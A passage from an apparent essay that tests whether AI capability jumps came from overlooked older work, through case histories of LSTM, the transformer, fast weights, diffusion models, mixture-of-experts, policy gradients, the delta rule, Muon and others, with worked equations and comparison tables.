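A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as speech, handwriting or text, one item at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier items. During training, backpropagation sends an error signal back through all those steps, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the signal remains after 100 steps, so the network cannot learn that the hundredth word depends on the first. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, supervised by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

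The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was their solution. It contains memory cells that keep their old contents and add to them:

*c*ₜ = *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*g*ₜ

Here *c*ₜ is the content of a cell at step *t*, *g*ₜ is the new information, and *i*ₜ is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it is added. Another gate controls how much of the content the rest of the network receives. The old content is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step, so the error signal doesn't fade on its way back through the cell. In *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that the network could learn connections across more than 1,000 steps, though only on artificial data.

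For about a decade, the main users of LSTM were Schmidhuber's group and its former members. They added a gate that lets a cell forget, and in 2009 LSTM networks built by Alex Graves, a former student of Schmidhuber's, won several handwriting recognition contests. In the mid-2010s, large technology companies adopted LSTM for speech recognition and translation, once they had the computing power and recordings to train large networks.

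Schmidhuber told Serious Science that by the end of the 2010s the 1997 paper was getting more citations a year than any other computer science paper of the twentieth century. Nature ranked it tenth among the papers most cited in 2023. Both figures date from two decades or more after publication, and neither shows when the citations began to rise or how much of the rise came from the growth of the field.

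LSTM passes the test of age, since roughly fifteen years separated its publication from its wide use. It also passes the test of connection, because the people who revived it had either invented it or learned it from its inventors. The evidence of neglect is weaker, because much of the delay came from a lack of data and computing power. LSTM also did not cause any of the four candidate jumps. It improved speech recognition and translation, but the transformer had replaced it by the time language models began to surprise people.

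### Attention and the transformer

Early translation systems based on recurrent networks compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers and generated the translation from that, which lost detail in long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention, which lets the system use every word of the original as it produces each word of the translation, drawing mostly on the relevant ones.

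In the version now in use, the network calculates three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query *q* of the current word with the key *k*ⱼ of each word so far by multiplying them item by item and adding up the products, written *k*ⱼ·*q*. The output is a weighted average of the values *v*ⱼ:

*y* = Σ *v*ⱼ exp(*k*ⱼ·*q*) / Σ exp(*k*ⱼ·*q*)

Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are all positive and add up to 1. If three words score 2, 1 and 0 in the comparison, their values get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%.

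The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, kept attention and dropped recurrence. It doesn't need a summary of the earlier words before it can process the next one, so training can process a whole passage at once, which suits graphics chips. The drawback is that it has to compare every word with all the earlier ones. A passage of 1,000 words needs about half a million comparisons, and one of 2,000 words needs about two million.

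The transformer came soon after the work it built on. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, cite three papers from 2016 and 2017 on self-attention, in which the words of a passage attend to one another, so the idea was under active development throughout the three years between Bahdanau's paper and the transformer. Researchers also responded quickly to the transformer paper in 2017. One quoted in Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* remembers reading it and immediately telling labmates that recurrent networks were dead. By 2019 other groups had used the design to take the lead in language modelling and question answering, which recurrent networks had dominated.

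The transformer clearly fails the tests of age and neglect. It passes the test of connection, because its builders were extending recent work they knew well, and ablations and scaling experiments suggest that it contributed a great deal. This counterexample matters more than one case in four normally would, because large language models and the reasoning models built from them are all transformers, so the design was part of at least two of the three candidate jumps since 2012.

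### What fast weights anticipated

Schmidhuber says that he published a form of the transformer in 1991 and that its central idea was not new in 2017. If he is right, the transformer, which is the main counterexample, also came from overlooked work.

The weights of an ordinary network stay fixed once training is over. Schmidhuber's design had two networks. A "slow" network with ordinary weights read the input and kept rewriting the weights of a "fast" network, so that the fast weights acted as a short-term memory. One way to rewrite them was to turn each input into two lists of numbers and add their outer product, the grid of all the products of an item from one list with an item from the other. In today's terms the two lists are a key and a value, and the fast weights *W* change by the rule

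*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ + *v*ᵢ ⊗ *k*ᵢ.

To retrieve something from the memory, the network multiplies the fast weights by a query, *y* = *Wq*.

Schlag and colleagues compare this with attention. Without the softmax, attention is Σ *v*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ·*q*). The same query appears in every term, so it can come outside the sum, which gives (Σ *v*ⱼ ⊗ *k*ⱼ)*q*, where the part in brackets is the fast-weight memory.

A small example illustrates the equivalence. Suppose the first key is (1, 0) with value 5, and the second is (0, 1) with value 9. The fast weights are then (5, 9), and the query (1, 0) retrieves 5. Attention without softmax gives 5 × 1 + 9 × 0, which is also 5. If we add a third key, (1, 1), with value 4, the fast weights become (9, 13) and the same query retrieves 9 instead of 5, because the new key overlaps with the first. Attention without softmax makes the same error, giving 5 + 0 + 4 = 9. A memory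 whose keys have *d* numbers can hold at most *d* values without such interference. An ordinary transformer avoids this limit by storing every key and value separately, in a memory that grows with the text.

The equivalence is therefore exact only for attention without softmax. It extends to "linear transformers", designs from about 2020 that replace exp(*k*·*q*) with a product of two simpler functions, one of the key and one of the query, though it leaves out normalisation, the division that makes the weights add up to 1. The equivalence doesn't extend to the 2017 transformer, because no finite pair of such functions reproduces the exponential exactly. The 1991 system also differed in smaller ways, since it applied its fast weights directly to the input instead of calculating a separate query, and it could pass the weights through a further function after each update. Nor does the equivalence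 cover the rest of the 2017 design, including its many parallel sets of attention weights and the training method that made it so fast on graphics chips.

Fast weights had precursors as well. Schlag and colleagues trace rapidly changing weights to Christoph von der Malsburg's work in 1981, and memories built from outer products to the early 1960s. They argue that the 1991 work was new because its network learned what to store.

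There is no sign that the old design influenced the transformer. Jimmy Ba and colleagues, including Hinton, had shown in 2016 that fast weights were equivalent to attention without normalisation, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) acknowledges, so the connection was available. But Schmidhuber complains, according to Analytics India Magazine, that Vaswani did not mention his work, and a missing citation is hardly evidence that the transformer drew on it. Someone might have built on the 1991 paper sooner, but they would have had neither the text nor the chips to show what it could do. Schmidhuber told Nature that some old AI papers lack recognition partly because their ideas came before they were feasible.

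The old work has had a clearer influence since 2020. To deal with interference, Schlag and colleagues borrowed a rule that Widrow and Hoff had published in 1960. Suppose the memory holds (5, 9) and the value for the key (1, 0) changes to 4. Simple addition would give (9, 9), so the memory would return 9 instead of 4. The 1960 rule looks up the current value, 5, and adds only the difference, −1, which gives (4, 9), so the memory returns 4. In *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers*, Irie and Gershman connect the same family of designs with state space models, a current alternative to standard attention. Researchers in this branch are building on papers from 1960 and 1991, and they cite them.

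### Credit and influence

Schmidhuber's claims extend beyond fast weights. In *Deep Learning*, a survey of his Munich laboratory's output over twelve months in 1990 and 1991, Schmidhuber (2019) says that many of the ideas behind modern AI date from that period, when few people were interested. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier lists the supposed descendants. Besides fast weights and the transformer, they include unsupervised pre-training, the "P" in ChatGPT, and an early version of the adversarial networks that later generated realistic images. akmaier also traces a line from Hochreiter's thesis to LSTM and then to residual networks, which made very deep networks trainable by letting signals skip layers.

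The evidence for these claims differs. The link from Hochreiter's thesis to LSTM is documented, because Hochreiter and his supervisor, Schmidhuber, later wrote the LSTM paper together. Schmidhuber and two colleagues applied a similar idea to deep networks in May 2015, seven months before the residual network appeared. The link from fast weights to the transformer is based on a resemblance that others worked out later.

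The best-known dispute over credit is about backpropagation. When Hinton won the Honda Prize, Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique listing six false or misleading attributions. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) prints Hinton's reply, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." Hinton wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his coauthors had failed to cite their predecessors because they did not know the history. He claimed only to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and said this made it popular. In 1995 Rumelhart had likewise counted at least three independent discoveries and allowed that he and his colleagues might have done better scholarship.

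The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Schmidhuber holds that inventors should get credit for inventing and popularisers for popularising, and that anyone who reinvents something must say so once they find out. In his reply, Hinton comes close to accepting this. The argument started again when Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, objected that the citation seemed to honour Hinton for inventing backpropagation, and quoted the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg in support of Werbos. Hinton himself, in the University of Toronto's *In his words*, named Rumelhart as one of his two main mentors.

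Liu usefully distinguishes "priority", which an inventor has by coming first, from "paternity", which an inventor has if later work descends from theirs. Linnainmaa has only priority, and Rumelhart only paternity. Liu gives Werbos both because neural network researchers took up his work after 1982, which seems generous, given that Rumelhart had never heard of him. Only paternity bears on whether overlooked papers lead to jumps. Linnainmaa's priority is therefore not evidence that they do, since the revival of the 1980s happened without him.

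The search for earlier versions of an idea also has no natural stopping point. The AlexNet paper cites a 2010 paper for its rectified linear units, but Schmidhuber's *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* dates them to Fukushima in 1969. Schmidhuber traces residual connections to 1991, while Liu finds one in a diagram in Frank Rosenblatt's 1962 book on the perceptron, an early neural network. Rosenblatt had no good way to train such a network, so no one could have learned from the diagram what the connection was for. If resemblances of this kind count as overlooked work, almost every system contains some, including those that produced no jump in capability.

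## Case histories since the transformer

Of the old methods that have come back since 2017, policy-gradient reinforcement learning is the one that clearly helped to produce a capability jump. It dates from 1992, and developers used it to train reasoning models, but researchers had been using it all along, so it was not overlooked. Diffusion models, which generate images, are a closer example of overlooked work, although the original paper was overlooked for only five years. Mixture-of-experts and the delta rule are much older, and they have mainly made language models cheaper to train and run.

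### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) took the idea from the physics of spreading fluids, such as a drop of ink in water. The program repeatedly added a little noise to a real image until none of the picture remained. A network then learned to reverse these steps one at a time. To make a new image, the program started from pure noise and applied the network repeatedly.

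Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, turned this into a method that worked well. In their version, the image after *t* steps is

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) *ε*

where *x*₀ is the original image, *ε* is random noise, and *a*ₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over 1,000 steps. With their settings, the program has multiplied the original by about 0.28 and the noise by 0.96 after 500 steps. By the last step, the original's multiplier is about 0.006. The network receives *x*ₜ and *t* and guesses the noise, and training reduces the squared error of the guess.

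The method also draws on score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005. A full model of photographs would assign a probability *p* = *φ*/*Z* to every possible image, where *φ* is a number the network can calculate and *Z* is the sum of *φ* over all images, which has far too many terms to compute. But log *p* = log *φ* − log *Z*, and *Z* is the same for every image, so it does not affect the slope of log *p*. A network can therefore learn this slope, called the score, without knowing *Z*. The score points towards more probable images, so following it gradually turns noise into a realistic image.

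In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his adviser generated good images by estimating scores at many levels of noise. Song had never heard of diffusion models until Jascha Sohl-Dickstein emailed him to point out the connection, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023). Jonathan Ho then combined the two lines of work. A careful reader might have made the connection earlier, because Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues cited Hyvärinen's paper in 2015, in a list of other ways to avoid the problem of *Z*.

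Quanta Magazine says the 2015 model lay dormant, and Sohl-Dickstein does not think people found it exciting at the time. That was understandable, because the leading method, generative adversarial networks (GANs), made much better pictures far faster. Sohl-Dickstein remembers having to squint to see a truck in one of the 2015 model's first outputs.

Ho and colleagues ran an ablation that shows what the 2015 method lacked. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. All four versions below used the same kind of network and the same set of small photographs.

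| What the network learned to predict | How training weighted the errors | FID |
|---|---|---|
| A less noisy image and its variance (closest to 2015) | Original weighting | 23.69 |
| A less noisy image | Original weighting | 13.22 |
| The noise | Original weighting | 13.51 |
| The noise | Equal weight at every noise level | 3.17 |

The big improvement came from predicting the noise and weighting all noise levels equally. Equal weighting stopped the network from concentrating on tiny amounts of noise that hardly affect how a picture looks. Predicting the noise did not help by itself, and equal weighting made training unstable when the network predicted the less noisy image instead. None of this needed new hardware, so in principle someone could have tried it in 2015. But Ho's network also used self-attention and other parts that researchers developed between 2015 and 2018, and the ablation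 does not show how good the images would have been without them. Two or three years is a reasonable guess at the avoidable delay.

Diffusion advanced the state of the art less than these figures suggest. A GAN had already reached an FID of 3.26 on the same photographs, and 2.67 when its developers gave it each picture's category. On larger pictures, Ho and colleagues claimed only that their quality was similar to an established GAN's. Diffusion models were far better than before but had barely improved on the record. The larger gains came over the next two years, when researchers improved the method further and used language models to steer it with text. The survey *Diffusion Models* (2022) describes how diffusion had by then ended the long dominance of GANs. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists later uses in video, protein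 design and weather forecasting.

Diffusion easily passes the connection test, and it clearly contributed to image generation. It only partly passes the neglect test, because the early images really were poor and five years is not very long. Image generation also has no capability record, like those for time horizons, that would show whether progress jumped.

### Mixture-of-experts

An ordinary network uses all its weights on every input. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a gating network that decides how much to use each one. Its output is

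*y* = Σ *G*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *G*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight the gate gives it. If the gate sets most of these weights to exactly zero, the computer can skip those experts. A layer with 64 experts of 10 million weights each, of which it uses two at a time, stores 640 million weights but calculates with only 20 million.

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the design in 1991 for a different reason. They wanted each expert to specialise, so that learning one part of a task would not disrupt what the network had learned about another. On a small vowel-recognition task, their system needed about half as many passes through the data as an ordinary network. But their gate gave every expert some weight, so the computer had to run all of them on every input and saved no computation there.

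Researchers kept working on mixtures of experts. Jordan and Jacobs published a version in 1994 in which gates choose among groups of experts, and others built mixtures from statistical models and support vector machines. A survey of this work, *Twenty Years of Mixture of Experts*, appeared in 2012. The use that matters today, making a network bigger without making it slower, had little appeal when networks were small and few people had enough data to train a large one.

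Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google made that use practical in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Their gate kept only the few highest weights and set the rest to zero, so a layer could have thousands of experts but run only a handful for each input. They also added a penalty for choosing the same experts too often, because those experts would otherwise get more training, improve and be chosen even more. Their model that used the least computation slightly beat the best published language model after the same number of passes through the text, with about 6% of the computation per word. For the largest layers they used gates in two levels, as Jordan and Jacobs had in 1994. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites both of the early papers, so it is clear that the method descends from them.

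Many of the largest models whose weights anyone can download now use the mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each word or word fragment. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion and uses 32 billion. DeepSeek's model therefore needs about an eighteenth of the computation of an ordinary network of the same size. The ordinary network would perform better, so the saving at equal performance is smaller.

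This case passes the tests of age and connection but not neglect, since the people who could have used sparse experts knew about the 1991 work. The idea also changed. An exact implementation of the 1991 paper would have produced specialisation but not the saving in computation that made the later design important. That saving contributes to capability indirectly, because developers can use the freed computation for larger models and more training.

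### Policy gradients and reasoning models

Backpropagation needs to know how the error changes when the output changes slightly. A correct or incorrect answer to a mathematics problem gives no such information, because there is only a mark at the end. Ronald Williams, who had published backpropagation with Rumelhart and Hinton in 1986, solved this problem in 1992 with a method he called REINFORCE. The model chooses its output at random according to its own probabilities, receives a reward *r*, and changes each weight *w* by

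Δ*w* = *α* (*r* − *b*) ∂log *p* / ∂*w*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the output it chose, *α* sets the step size, and *b* is a baseline, usually the average reward. The output becomes more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Methods that follow or refine this rule are called policy gradients.

Suppose a model can give two answers and gives the right one 20% of the time. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, so the average reward is 0.2. If *α* is 1 and the weights are the two scores that the softmax converts into probabilities, giving the right answer once raises its probability from 20% to 47%. Giving the wrong answer once raises the right answer's probability only to 21%, because the wrong answer was already likely and its reward of 0 is close to the average.

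Policy gradients never went out of use. Richard Sutton and colleagues gave them a firmer mathematical basis in 2000, and roboticists used them to teach robots to walk. Google DeepMind used REINFORCE to improve the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016. OpenAI published a more stable policy gradient method, proximal policy optimisation, in 2017 and used it a few years later to train the models behind ChatGPT to give answers that people preferred.

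OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 but kept most of the training method secret. DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025, in its paper on DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, the company took DeepSeek-V3's base model, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it with reinforcement learning alone. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its written reasoning grew much longer, although the company had not rewarded length.

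DeepSeek's version of the method has the model answer each question several times. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

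That requirement probably explains most of the wait. With 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of getting at least one right answer. A model that solves it once in a thousand attempts has less than a 2% chance, so nearly all its training is wasted. Before developers had language models that sometimes solved hard problems by themselves, the 1992 rule had almost no correct answers to reinforce. The arrival of strong base models set off the jump, together with large collections of problems whose answers a computer can check.

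DeepSeek's experiment is the best evidence in any of these cases that a method contributed to the gain, because the models before and after training differ only in the reinforcement learning. It is less certain what the model learned. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that base models could solve as many problems as their trained versions, or more, if they had enough attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the model reliable at reasoning it could already do occasionally. A model that is right the first time is still far more useful than one that is right once in a hundred tries, so the finding changes the explanation of the gain more than its size.

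Reasoning models are the best supported of the four candidate jumps, and the reinforcement learning method that trained them was 32 years old. But the method was in textbooks and the leading laboratories used it every day, so searching neglected papers would not have helped predict this jump. Someone might have predicted it by noticing that base models had begun to solve mathematics problems often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

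### The delta rule

The oldest revived idea is Widrow and Hoff's 1960 rule for training a single layer, also known as the delta rule. In 2021 Schlag and colleagues used it to correct values in the memory of a linear transformer, where simply adding new values to old ones lets them pile up. The rule was not obscure, since engineers had used it for decades in filters that cancel echoes on telephone lines.

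In practice, the model adds only a fraction *β* of the difference between the new value *v* and the value its memory *S* holds for the key *k*, as *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) describes. *FG²-GDN* (2026) derives this correction from the squared error of the stored value, (*v* − *Sk*)²/2. A small gradient descent step on that error adds *β*(*v* − *Sk*)*k* to the memory. The model therefore does a little training as it reads, updating its memory instead of its weights.

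A later version, Gated DeltaNet, also lets old contents fade. With a fading factor of 0.9, a memory of (5, 9) first fades to (4.5, 8.1). If the new value for the key (1, 0) is 4, the stored value of 4.5 is 0.5 too high. With *β* = 0.5, the model subtracts half of that difference and ends with (4.25, 8.1).

In 2021 the obstacle to using the delta rule was speed. When a memory is updated by simple addition, a graphics chip can process many words at once, because the order of the additions doesn't matter. Under the delta rule, each correction depends on what the memory contains after the previous one, which seems to force the chip to go word by word. *MDN* (2026) describes the rule as computationally difficult until 2024, when Songlin Yang and colleagues found an efficient way to process text in chunks. Each correction multiplies the memory by a matrix of the form *I* − *βkk*ᵀ, where *I* is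 the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), Yang's method writes a long product of these matrices in a compact form that suits the chip. Numerical analysts had published that form in 1987, so the revival depended on a second old idea from another field.

Developers adopted the result quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from autumn 2025, use three layers of this kind for every layer of full attention, and Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet again in Qwen3.5 in 2026. Because a delta layer's memory does not grow with the text, replacing three of every four full-attention layers cuts the stored data for a long text by about three-quarters. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) cites evidence that such hybrids can match or exceed the quality of full attention.

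The rule may also make models somewhat more capable. If *β* is large enough, a correction can overshoot and reverse the sign of a stored number, which lets a model track a changing state, such as whether someone has pressed a switch an odd or even number of times. So far, though, the main benefit is that processing long texts takes fewer computing resources. The rule was more than sixty years old, but it fails the neglect test because the most recent delay was due to the lack of a fast algorithm.

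### Muon

The optimiser Muon looks like a clearer case of neglected earlier work. An optimiser is the rule that converts the gradients from backpropagation into changes to the weights, and for nearly a decade most developers used one called AdamW. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon as a rival in 2024. A 2022 paper had described a very similar method, but apparently nobody cited it until Muon's developers did.

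Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. The matrix's gradient is usually large in a few directions and tiny in many others, so ordinary training makes slow progress in the small ones. Muon orthogonalises the update, which makes its size the same in every direction. This can be done exactly by splitting the gradient into *UΣV*ᵀ, where *Σ* holds the sizes, and keeping only *UV*ᵀ. Muon approximates this by repeatedly applying a polynomial to the gradient. With the polynomial 2*x* − 1.5*x*³ + 0.5*x*⁵, a size of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00 over five rounds. Each round needs only matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do very fast.

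The ignored paper is Tuddenham, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2022), *Orthogonalising gradients to speed up neural network optimisation*. In their tests with untuned settings, orthogonalising the gradients raised one small network's accuracy from 79.1% to 87.1%. But with settings that other researchers had carefully tuned for the standard method, the standard method reached 91.2% and orthogonalising reached 90.2%. Tuddenham and colleagues lacked the resources to tune their own method as thoroughly, and they expected the standard one to do better after enough tuning, so a reader in 2022 had no strong reason to switch.

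The 2022 method also differed from Muon in two important ways. First, it calculated the exact split, which the researchers found could take too much computation to be practical for dense layers, the kind that make up most of a transformer. They suggested that a fast, approximate algorithm would solve this problem, and Muon later used one. Second, the 2022 method orthogonalised each gradient before averaging it with earlier ones, whereas Muon averages first.

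For a single weight, orthogonalising the gradient keeps only its sign. Suppose the true gradient is 1 and noise makes four successive measurements 11, −9, 11 and −9. Their average is 1, which has the correct sign. If the program takes the signs first, it averages +1, −1, +1 and −1 and gets zero. *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026) proves a version of this for whole grids, under simplified assumptions about the noise. In tests on a small language model, longer averaging brought Muon's updates closer to the true gradient's direction but hardly helped the 2022 order, which orthogonalises before averaging.

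This kind of update predates the 2022 paper. Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying Shampoo*, credit its use in neural networks to two 2015 papers by David Carlson and colleagues. One of them, *Preconditioned Spectral Descent for Deep Learning*, presented it as a way to exploit a geometry that earlier optimisers had not used. Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, gives the same update when its averaging is switched off. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed this out in 2024 and proposed the fast approximation, and Muon grew out of their work. Muon's developers added Carlson's papers to their account of earlier research only in July 2025.

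Muon is therefore an ambiguous example of a jump that came from overlooked work. Its documented development drew on Shampoo, a well-known method, and the 2015 and 2022 papers look more like earlier versions of the same idea than sources for it. Those papers were neglected, however, and someone who had combined them with a fast approximation dating from about 1970 might have had Muon several years sooner.

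The size of Muon's gain is disputed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that Muon reaches the same error in about half as many training steps as AdamW, and that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 adopted it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares published speed-ups of 1.1 to 2 times, and traces some of the largest claims for new optimisers to comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), found a speed-up of about 10% for models with 1.2 billion weights, and 20–30% for a later variant.

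These figures measure training data or steps, and the result can differ when measured by time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data. AdamW was still faster at training the small language models, because Muon's calculations took more than half the training time. That share should be far lower in large training runs, which process many more words between updates. Eschenhagen and colleagues also found that well-tuned versions of Shampoo learned at least as much as Muon from the same data. A twofold saving would be valuable to a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but it is too small to produce a capability jump by itself.

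### Revivals without a jump

All the cases so far are famous because the old idea eventually worked. Judging whether old ideas are a promising place to look also requires examining revivals that have had little effect.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are the best-known recent example. Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable. Multiplication, for instance, needs only addition, subtraction and squaring, because *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4. Robert Hecht-Nielsen connected the theorem to neural networks in 1987, but two years later Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio called it irrelevant, because the functions it requires can be too jagged for a network to learn.

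Ziming Liu and colleagues revived the idea in April 2024. Their network learns a separate smooth curve for each connection instead of using weights and a fixed function. They also used more layers than the theorem calls for, which makes it easier to avoid jagged functions. On small scientific problems the network was accurate with few weights, and people could sometimes read a formula off its curves. The paper attracted a lot of attention, but Liu and colleagues reported that training was typically ten times slower than for an ordinary network with as many weights. Runpeng Yu and colleagues later compared the two kinds of network at equal size and computation. They found that ordinary networks did better on images, language and sound, and that the new ones did better only at representing formulas.

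John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns and recovers a complete one from a damaged copy. It can hold only about 14 random patterns for every 100 units before it makes serious errors. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield showed how to store far more, and in 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues published a modern Hopfield network for continuous patterns, whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of units. This network compares the damaged copy with every stored pattern, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the patterns. For example, if the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the scores are multiplied by 10 before the softmax, the network returns (0.998, 0.002) for the damaged copy (0.8, 0.2).

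"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" (Ramsauer et al., 2020) revived a type of memory network from 1982, with a new update rule that is the attention calculation transformers had used since 2017. The revival helped explain why attention works, and it has had some specialised uses, such as classifying immune-system data. It could hardly cause a jump, because the leading systems already contained its central operation. If the paper had come out in 2013, it might have been one of the most important in the field.

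Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and Muon were both revivals that drew on old, respectable mathematics and had energetic advocates. In 2024, a forecaster looking for neglected ideas about to return would have had at least as much reason to pick the networks as Muon.

### The cases compared

The table measures each gap from an early publication of the idea to the work that made it important in machine learning. Where the starting point is debatable, it gives a range or a second figure. Three of the methods are closely tied to candidate jumps: convolutional networks to image recognition, the transformer to large language models, and policy gradients to reasoning models. Researchers had neglected only one of these, convolutional networks. The cases are too few and too famous to show how often jumps come from overlooked work.

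| Case | Gap | Neglect | Trigger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 16 years (1970–1986) | High among neural network researchers | Independent reinvention and a clear demonstration | Overlooked, but not the cause of a jump |
| Convolutional networks | 23–33 years, about 3 of them avoidable | High in computer vision, low elsewhere | Graphics chips and ImageNet | Strongest case, though nobody measured its share of the gain |
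| Long short-term memory | About 15 years | Low to moderate | More data and computing power | Known but impractical, with no candidate jump |
| Attention and the transformer | 3 years (2014–2017) | None | A design that trains on whole passages at once | Large contribution from recent work |
| Diffusion models | 5 years, or 15 from score matching | Moderate | A better training objective and better networks | Partly overlooked, with a large effect that took years to build |
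| Mixture-of-experts | 26 years (1991–2017) | Low | Sparse gates and much larger models | Known, and changed to serve a new purpose; lower cost |
| Policy gradients | 32 years (1992–2024) | None | Strong base models and checkable problems | Helped cause a jump, but not overlooked |
| Delta rule | 61–65 years | None | A fast training algorithm in 2024 | Known but impractical in this use; lower cost |
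| Muon | 9 years, or 2 from the 2022 paper | High for the earliest papers | Fast approximation and averaging first | Mostly a separate route to the same idea, with a modest saving |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | 37 years, or 67 from the theorem | Moderate, after an early rebuttal | Learnable curves and more layers | Little effect so far |
| Modern Hopfield networks | 34–38 years | Low | New rules that store far more patterns | Matched a calculation already in use |

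## Time lags between ideas and breakthroughs, and why ideas waited

The gaps in the case histories run from three years to more than sixty. A long gap may not mean that researchers overlooked something. Alexander Wissner-Gross offered another explanation for similar gaps in *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), a short essay for the website Edge. He worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years.

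| Advance | Algorithm | Age (years) | Dataset | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess win over Garry Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
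| IBM Watson's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture-of-experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, including Wikipedia | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's object recognition, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross thought a shortage of data might have been holding progress back, because the datasets were so much newer than the algorithms. He suggested that the key algorithms are "often latent" in the literature until a large, high-quality dataset becomes available and somebody tunes them for current hardware. If so, a field that put more effort into building datasets might get its breakthroughs about ten times faster.

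### Testing the tally

A short lag between a dataset's release and a breakthrough does not by itself show that the dataset determined the timing, because anything that people replace often will always be fairly new. Suppose researchers replace their standard dataset every five years and breakthroughs come at random. The dataset in use at each breakthrough will be two and a half years old on average, close to Wissner-Gross's figure of 2.7 years, even though datasets had no effect on the timing. It is still reasonable to suspect that the newest ingredient was the one holding up a breakthrough, since a system that needs an algorithm, a dataset and a fast computer cannot work until the last of them arrives.

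The tally leaves out computers, which people also replace often. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about 500-fold in the 18 years that the average algorithm waited. In the chess case, the answer depends on which ingredient is chosen. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, credits Deep Blue's win to massive search on special hardware and does not mention the grandmaster games. Those games biased the program towards moves that strong players had chosen, and in at least one game it played on without them once it had a comfortable position from the opening.

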